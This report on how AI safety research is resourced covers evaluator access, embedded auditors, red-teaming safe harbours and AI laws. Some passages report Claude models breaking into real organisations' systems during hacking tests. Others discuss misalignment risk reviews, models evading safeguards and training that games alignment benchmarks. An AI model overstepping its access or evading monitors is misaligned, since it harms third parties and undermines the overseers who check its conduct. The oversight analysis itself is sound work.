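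Most papers didn't say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors careful enough to report dates may also choose better models, so the true figure for the rest could lie anywhere between 3.52 points and the figure based on estimated dates.

Testing an old model is a bigger problem when the authors generalise from it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap model with its reasoning turned off. Authors could easily fix this by naming the model, its settings and the test date in the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor did not test whether a newer model would do better.

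### Findings that outlast a model

Preprints reduce the delay caused by slow journals, but they can't make up for testing old models. Three preprints in the 40-paper audit appeared on July 15, 2026, and the newest model each one tested was already an estimated 455 to 722 days old. Readers also have to judge a preprint without the help of peer review, though another team can often rerun the test if the authors share their materials.

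Much academic work applies to more than one model. The medical advice study's 2026 scores would soon be out of date, but OpenAI could use its questions, the matched versions in good and poor English, and its grading method to test the next model before launch. Bin Tareaf and colleagues likewise suggest planning trials so that researchers can replace the model.

Mathematical results last longer still. About ten years ago, university researchers proved that some popular definitions of fairness usually can't all hold at once. For example, a bank's model that predicts who will default on a loan might seem equally good for two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags half of the people who will default, and half of its flags are correct.

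| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will default | 200 | 100 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 100 | 50 |
| Reliable borrowers the model flags | 100 | 50 |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

A reliable borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged by mistake as one in the other group. No newer model can remove this conflict between kinds of fairness while the groups default at different rates, unless it makes no mistakes. A bank that understands the proof knows it has to choose which kind of fairness matters most, and can do so before training a model.

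Long-term studies are also valuable because they measure what happens to people in real life as the products they use change. A study of whether students who rely on a chatbot learn less over two years has to last two years. The company will replace the model several times in that period, and the students will use each new version. Researchers may not be able to tell which version caused an effect.

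Tests become less useful as models approach the top score, as they nearly have on HealthBench, so someone has to keep writing harder ones. A company about to decide whether to launch a model also needs results for that specific model. A university can provide a good test, but someone with early access to the model has to run it.

In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and instead judge the quality of research, keep track of where knowledge comes from, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This division of labour is sensible, but checking a company's claim about a frontier model can take many of the same chips, engineers and permissions that the company needed to make the claim.

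### Company money

Critics worry that companies can steer academic research by paying for it, even if nobody forbids a topic. If a company gives a professor free use of its model but no data about its customers, the professor can study the model's reasoning at little cost but will find it almost impossible to study customers' wellbeing. A professor who also works for the company may avoid a subject that would embarrass colleagues. Strauss and colleagues add that academic partnerships typically restrict what researchers can see and require the company's approval before publication.

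Hao and colleagues found that, among the foundation-model papers that identified their type of funder, 29% had money from companies and 85% had money from governments, with some receiving both. Only about 15% of all the papers gave information on funding, so the true shares could be quite different.

There is less evidence that company funding changes what academics study. Hagendorff and Meding analyzed 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019 and, according to Färber and Tampakis, found that academic papers took up fashionable topics about two years after company papers. Academics may have chosen topics that attracted funding, or companies may have had the chips to try new ideas first. Hagendorff and Meding also found no significant difference in how often academic and company papers mentioned effects on society. A better test would follow professors before and after they accepted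 company funding and compare them with similar colleagues who never did.

Government money influences research too. Allen and Taufer warn that universities may hire staff and plan courses around a few national priorities, and that professors who need grants for promotion may study what is fundable instead of what they think matters most. A government programme on AI may produce too many papers on AI. Company money poses a particular problem because the funder often makes the product under study, and its programme may produce too few papers on the company's own mistakes.

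Collaboration also has benefits. Companies have the models, usage data and engineers, and academics can spend years on a question that no launch depends on. Company involvement doesn't always make research flattering; Microsoft researchers helped write Deng and colleagues' critical review of responsible AI in industry. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers co-written by the companies and universities they studied, so there seems to be room for more collaboration.

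The terms of a collaboration matter more than whether it exists. A contract can give a company, say, 30 days to check a paper for security problems but no power to block publication. Computing credits can work with any developer's models. Companies can also pay into a fund that someone else distributes, as Anthropic does with the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Researchers would then have less reason to please a particular donor, although companies might still stop contributing if they disliked the results.

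### What could help?

#### Public computing power

The largest public machines are powerful enough for a lot of safety research. Germany's JUPITER has 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)*. In one day it could supply 576,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times what OpenAI used for the measured part of Astra's red-teaming. A team with four GPUs would need more than 16 years to supply that many. JUPITER is still a small part of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If each of its chips counts as one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, its share is about 0.14%.

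The harder problem is getting time on such a machine, because scientists in many fields share it. A funder could reserve a few days a year for safety studies that need thousands of chips at once. This would help those studies more than giving every department two more GPUs, though the extra GPUs would help more people.

Allen and Taufer report that the US pilot of the National AI Research Resource reached every state and helped about 900 research teams and educators in its first 30 months. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. According to AI Compute Access, NSF had planned to spread up to that amount over five years, which would be about $7 million a year. The centre will allocate computing time, build a website for applicants and tell researchers what is available, so its budget does not pay for chips.

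An older NSF programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions and approves small allocations quickly, but its current funding ends in 2027. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of these national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer ask whether the new system will do better at reaching researchers at other institutions.

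The number of teams measures activity. To judge how well these programmes support responsible AI research, funders would also need to record how many projects studied safety, what they found, and whether any developer used the results. Counting only users would favour many small projects over the few large ones that most need a public machine.

#### Faster grants

Allen and Taufer point out that short funding deadlines favour universities that already have a team, partners and administrators ready. In March 2026, for example, the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science and set the first deadline about six weeks later. A researcher with a heavy teaching load may have a better idea but no time to find partners. Small grants with a two-page application would be fairer, and a funder could approve some groups in advance so that they could start as soon as a new problem appeared.

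A faster grant also won't necessarily make the tested model newer at publication. In the medical advice example, the team chose its model on the day the experiments began. If the grant decision had taken one month instead of six, the team would have started earlier, but its model would still have been 260 days old at publication. Fast grants mainly help researchers take up a new question while it still matters.

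To make its results more current, the team would need to rerun its test on the newest model just before submitting the paper. Journals' median delay of 137 days would then account for most of the model's age at publication. Rerunning an automated test might take a few days and some money for access to the model. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) proposes including computing time in research grants, and notes that NSF and the Department of Energy have begun arranging for grant holders to use commercial models. Gringras and Salahshoor also want funders to provide access, if researchers report exactly what they tested.

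#### People who stay

Researchers can reuse a safety test only if its code still runs. The same 2025 report on AI and the sciences warns that academic software often stops working when the people who wrote it change jobs or the funding ends. It suggests hiring research software engineers, who help scientists build and maintain their programs. One such engineer could keep a dozen published safety tests working on new models, which might be more useful than a dozen new tests that nobody maintains.

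Universities could also share research posts with public institutes. Someone who spent two days a week at the UK's AI Security Institute would learn which results evaluators need before a launch, and could spend the other three developing tests for the following year. A similar post at a company would provide more inside knowledge but would need firm guarantees of the right to publish. Short posts are less useful, because a researcher who leaves after a year takes much of that experience with them.

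#### Studies of systems in use

The shortage of evidence is worst for systems that people already rely on. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 678 publications on medical AI systems that act with some independence, but only seven used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. (A prospective study follows people forward in time instead of relying on old records.) Among publications on safety guardrails of any kind, 0.71% used one of these designs.

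Strauss and colleagues propose that companies open some of their usage data to outsiders in high-risk areas. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. The data would include records of what the system did and which version was running, so that researchers could connect a harm with a particular change. Companies and researchers who followed the rules would get some protection from lawsuits. Companies already have software for recording such data, which they use to monitor their own products.

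Privacy is the main difficulty. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and marriages, and removing their names may not hide who they are. Strauss and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. This works well for common patterns, such as how often a million users ask about medicines, but the noise can hide a harm that affects 20 people. Auditors would need to study those cases under stricter controls.

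Researchers can avoid part of the problem by collecting data directly from users. Several thousand volunteers could share their conversations and answer regular questions about their health, work and friendships for five years. The volunteers would not be typical of all users, and the study would cost far more than testing a model with a set of questions. But researchers could publish the results without any company's permission and follow the same people through dozens of model releases.

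## How do outside researchers get to test a model before release?

Outside researchers can test a model before release only if its developer gives them access. Academics usually apply to an early-access programme. UK and US government institutes work under agreements with the developer, as do specialist evaluators such as METR. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let some evaluators work inside the company. None of these researchers can order a developer to delay a launch, though they can persuade it to.

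| Route | Who chooses and pays | What testers may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access programme | The company chooses among applicants, who usually bring their own funding | The unreleased model | Their research, within the company's terms |
| Specialist evaluator | The company chooses; it pays some evaluators, and donors fund others | The model, and sometimes internal documents | Their own report, often after the company has reviewed it |
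| Government institute | The company and the government agree on the tests; taxpayers pay | The model, its safeguards and sometimes special versions | Their own findings, within the agreement |
| Evaluators inside the company | The company chooses; the company or donors pay | Internal tools, training and staff, to very different degrees | Their own assessments, with redactions |

### Early access for academics

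In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to its next frontier models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that they build new evaluations, or show under controlled conditions how a reasoning model could cause serious harm, preferably in ways that widely used models could not. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, three weeks later, which left little time for a new study before the launch.

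OpenAI described the programme as an addition to its formal testing, so no launch had to wait for the results. That makes the programme better for building tests for later models than for judging the current one. It is also a weak check on OpenAI, because the company chooses who takes part, and researchers who hope to be chosen again have some reason to soften their criticism.

### Specialist evaluators

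Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio work more closely with developers, and their results often appear in system cards. The developer still decides which evaluators to invite and what to show them.

METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator with that much funding can afford to lose a developer's fee, but losing the developer's cooperation would be harder to absorb because it would then have no unreleased models to test.

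Preparing for an outside check can itself reveal a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

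But outside testers can also create risks. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. METR also had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but developers have good reason to be careful about what data evaluators take away.

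### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't depend on developers for money. They can also consult government weapons experts, who know things a university team can't look up. A government may still go easy on a developer it hopes will invest in the country.

AISI has published awkward findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides its results on Astra, it reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic plans to assess separately. AISI could describe what it had found about Astra by launch day, but it could not make OpenAI wait for the rest of its tests. Both institutes need developers to agree to early access unless a law makes audits compulsory.

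### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and why. METR has checked several of them. The earliest covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might, on its own initiative, do something that contributed to a later disaster. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR an unredacted draft, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

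METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the next report, from February 2026. One covered the original report, and the other took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. An appendix listed the differences, so readers could see how the exchange with the company had affected the outcome.

The best-known review is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that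 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

It may seem odd to accept a conclusion while rejecting so much of the argument for it. A rough calculation with made-up figures shows how both can be right:

chance of catastrophe = chance of harmful aims × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the model is capable enough

If these chances are 10%, 50% and 0.2%, the result is 0.01%. If a later model has the same chance of harmful aims and the same safeguards, but a 20% chance of being capable enough, the result rises to 1%, a hundred times higher, even though the company's alignment work is no worse. A more capable model might also be better at evading the safeguards, which would raise the figure further. METR's agreement therefore applied to the models of July 2026 and is weak evidence about their successors.

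Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but a document written by the company was unlikely to contain evidence that the company had overlooked. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

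The review came out about three months after the date of the risk assessment, too late to delay the models it covered. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime. The review could still help with later decisions if Anthropic used it to improve the next report.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted outside evaluators to be involved much earlier. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

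The proposal was the first part of a three-part plan to slow AI development. The other parts involve cooperation among companies and among governments. A promise to slow down is more useful if somebody trustworthy can check whether a company has kept it. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its rivals. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access.

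The main advantage of having evaluators present during training is that they don't have to fit all their testing into the last week before launch. They could also learn how the version they tested differs from the one that ships. In principle, they could raise a problem while there was still time to retrain the model.

#### What Anthropic has done

On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, which could pay for far more staff than METR has.

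Anthropic is paying Accenture, the firm that will evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in a leading developer's models looking safe.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team started in October. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encouraged its employees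 to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic also gave up its veto. Under the new terms, it can only require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

#### More access, less evidence

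On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a much deeper look at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR had seen a private version of the August risk report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

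This disagreement matters because a company that interprets its threshold in its own favor can avoid a safety requirement without breaking a rule. Outsiders can challenge that interpretation only if they know roughly what the company knows.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had announced far narrower categories for redaction. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

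METR had limited access for its October review, and Anthropic redacted nothing. For the November review, METR had deep access but could show readers only a minority of its best evidence, so the public got a better-informed judgement but had to take more of it on trust.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because auditors need clear claims to check and accepted ways to check them. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and good results on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Researchers can't develop better standards if a few insiders see the evidence and everyone else sees only their conclusions.

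The November assessment supports Cotra's argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. A second opinion would help most when the evidence is this ambiguous. But Anthropic also has a safety reason for secrecy. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could accelerate the progress that worries METR. A reasonable compromise would be to show the redacted evidence to another evaluator or a government institute, which could then say whether it reached the same conclusion.

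#### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI began a smaller programme on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The last two specialise in working out what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for agreeing the scope of each project, working in a secure on-site environment, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

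NPR reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's pilot fell far short of Altman's promise of employee-level access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in without being forced to. He also noted that OpenAI linked the pilot to its voluntary commitments to the White House without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

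A limited pilot can still be useful. If OpenAI wants to know whether its monitors catch misconduct, four assessors with well-defined projects may find out faster than a team free to investigate anything. But assessors who can look only where the company has agreed to let them are unlikely to find a problem that nobody at the company has thought of. OpenAI could fairly call this a first phase if it widens their access later.

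### Can insiders stay independent?

A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, responded to the companies' offers by listing conditions the companies should meet before evaluators moved in, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Other critics doubted that METR was the right organisation for the work.

Gyges (2026) answers the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

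Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's record since then weakens part of the criticism. METR called a risk report far from adequate and suggested that its host had missed its own warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Still, these findings come from the first weeks of the arrangement. Evaluators who share an office and a canteen with the staff they assess may become more forgiving over several years, even if nobody pressures them.

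Bank examiners have legal authority that METR's researchers lack, but even they may face pressure over their findings. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her the next year. Segarra said she had refused to soften a critical finding about the bank. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her over her performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

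Gyges' point about revocable access is the hardest to answer. Anthropic could partly address it by promising several months' notice before ending an evaluator's access and by letting the evaluator publish a final report. Rotating evaluation staff between companies would help with the problem of friendships with company employees, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works. Pooled funding would weaken evaluators' financial tie to the company. All of these measures would make it easier for an evaluator to object to a launch, though none would let the evaluator stop it.

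### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them, which can be risky for those employees. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026 after accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

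Korbak, METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. But he wrote that "talking to METR" was his job, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later said that they had broken "clear policies", but did not explain publicly what each had done.

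In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues gave three quite different accounts:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's unfinished policies for the investigation.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors. He said board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
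- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for its removal, but the IT department failed to act. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

By the researchers' account, only two of the three cases involved outside contacts. The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI could settle that by publishing the rules, but it may not be able to show how anyone broke them without revealing the information it wants to protect. The researchers face the same difficulty in defending themselves.

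OpenAI has a reasonable case for strict rules on what staff may tell outsiders. The break-in investigation involved details of its security, and an employee who decides alone what to share can make an irreversible mistake. Attackers also target evaluators, as METR's own incidents show. A company may also be more willing to admit outsiders if it trusts its staff to respect the limits.

The researchers argue that an investigation can't work if every conversation has to go through lawyers. METR's investigators could request only documents they knew existed, and a frank technical contact could tell them what to ask for. If employees start to think a helpful answer might get them fired, evaluators will still have formal access but learn much less from it.

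Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. The work continued, and METR was one of the four organisations in the November pilot. It is much harder to tell whether employees still speak to assessors as openly as before.

Anthropic's terms for METR suggest a way to reduce the conflict. They let evaluators hear almost anything and mostly restrict what they publish. Employees can then answer questions without judging whether the answers are too sensitive, because someone else will check them before publication. This requires a lot of trust in the evaluators, but much less guesswork from the staff.

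### Testing without an invitation

Most researchers never get early access, so they test models after release through ordinary accounts. Their findings can still affect the next launch. But a company's terms of service usually forbid users from provoking harmful answers, which red-teamers have to do.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that these rules were discouraging honest research because researchers feared that a company would suspend their accounts or sue them. They did not think early-access programmes solved the problem, because such programmes admit too few kinds of people and let the company choose who takes part. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting their proposals.

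Researchers have asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow reasonable rules on disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also agree not to close their accounts for this work. Trusted universities or other bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

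A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but a safe harbour can exclude anyone who harms people or ignores the disclosure rules, so it wouldn't protect a criminal who used a jailbreak to do harm. Deciding which accounts to suspend is harder, because an honest red-teamer and an attacker may type the same prompts on the first day of testing. Vouching helps established academics more than talented amateurs with no institution.

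A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and another group of colleagues addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard report form, so that engineers could reproduce a problem quickly, and wanted companies to accept reports on a much wider range of flaws than conventional security holes. They also called for a shared system to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only OpenAI may leave Google's and Anthropic's customers exposed.

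Companies have taken up parts of both proposals. Several already had policies protecting people who looked for ordinary security holes, but these often excluded tests of what a model would say or do. OpenAI and Anthropic have since run bounty programmes that pay selected people to break the safeguards on particularly dangerous subjects. Participants have permission to test, but the company chooses the subject and may require secrecy. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

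Shared reporting of flaws has made less progress. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Such exchanges can warn several developers about the same jailbreak, but the arrangement is among companies, so an independent researcher who finds a flaw in five models may still have to report it separately for each one.

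## What do laws and public commitments require?

No law in the United States or the European Union sets a minimum amount of staff, money or computing power for AI safety research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, requiring "adequate" resources for testing and giving 20 business days as an example of enough time. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish and follow safety rules, but only Illinois will require an outside audit, from 2028. Six companies promised audits much sooner in the White House Accord of September 2026, but they face no penalty for breaking that promise.

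| Instrument | Staff, money and compute | Testing time | Outside review | Who has to follow it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | Adequate amounts, no figures | Enough for competent tests, such as 20 business days | Required, with two exceptions | Companies that sign; others must meet the EU's AI Act another way | Under the Act, recalls and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
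| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No minimum | No minimum | Not required, but companies must disclose how far outsiders took part | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | No minimum | No minimum | Much as in California | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
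| Illinois' SB 315 (from January 2027) | No minimum | No minimum | Yearly audit from 2028 | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Federal executive order (June 2026) | No minimum | Up to a month for government tests | Government review | Companies that volunteer | No penalty |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | An internal team of any size | No minimum | An outside auditor | Six companies | No penalty |

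### The EU code

The EU AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must still comply with the Act. The European Commission (2025) listed xAI as having signed only the safety chapter.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which appears in full on a Future of Life Institute page, calls for a company's management to oversee the staff, money, information and computing power that go to the people responsible for serious risks. Under the chapter, teams that test models should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineers who can fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is.

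The 20 business days are only an example, so a company could defend a shorter period for a familiar automated test, while a laboratory study may need much longer. The three-day testing windows of 2026 were therefore not automatically breaches. But outside evaluators are also supposed to get adequate time, so a company that gives them three days should be able to explain why that was enough.

A company can skip outside testing in two situations. In the first, the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that went through the full assessment or was on the market before the code came out, and its benchmark scores are at most slightly higher. This exception makes sense for a company that releases small updates every few weeks, but most new flagship models shouldn't qualify, since their developers sell them as more capable. In the second, the company has searched early and still can't find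 a qualified evaluator, which could happen often when many launches fall close together.

The code's most useful requirement for connecting research to release is that the company send a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by launch day. The company has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It also has to describe the access and resources its testers received. Regulators could compare these reports to see, for example, whether a company gives testers three days or a month. But the public may never see the comparison, and the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch.

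The code also covers reporting lines. A company can satisfy the rules on responsibility by meeting several conditions, including that the executive who monitors serious risks does not also run research or product development. OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president in July 2026, so to use this route it would need to give the monitoring job to a different executive. Otherwise, it would have to persuade regulators that its own arrangement works as well.

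Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every company following the code has to assess. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the pre-release tests in its own framework in April 2025, so on this risk the code requires more than the company had chosen to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

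Enforcement will depend partly on staff. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and recall them were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They expected the rules to cover between five and 15 companies, so a unit of that size would have roughly seven to 20 people per company. But they warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier.

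### Three state laws

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how the company uses outside experts. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to use any.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The act now requires companies to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

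Illinois followed in July 2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, its definitions and requirements are nearly identical to those of the other two laws, except for the audit. The law firm Cooley (2026) described the audit as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work.

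*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor will check whether a company follows its own published standards. A company that promises four weeks of outside testing and provides three fails, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and provides three days may well pass. California's law has a similar weakness, because a company can be fined for breaking its framework but chooses most of what goes into it. Lawyers at a cautious company will want to remove exact numbers, which are the easiest part for outsiders to check.

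The fines are also small. In the earlier example, the company would lose $15 million by delaying ten days, even after counting the losses it might avoid, so a single $1 million fine would not change its decision. A fine of 3% of turnover could change it. For a company with Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, that fine would be up to $135 million, and even a one-in-eight chance of paying that much would make the delay worthwhile.

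All three state laws focus on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone cause mass casualties, so they do little for research on fairness or privacy. They also may not last, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws if Congress enacted it, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

### Federal promises

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The final order cut the period to 30 days and made participation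 voluntary.

The administration kept the details of the process confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Trump in a coalition letter to publish them. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what it does with a bad result.

The government can still stop a release by other means. In June, days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The directive gave officials more power over the model than any of the AI safety laws would have. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so they give companies little guidance on how much testing is enough and are poorly suited to addressing harms to customers at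 home.

#### The White House Accord

Trump signed the Accord on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX owns. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

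The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the White House agreed on these, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

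The auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check. They also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep every promise that has a date and still release several models before its first audit is complete.

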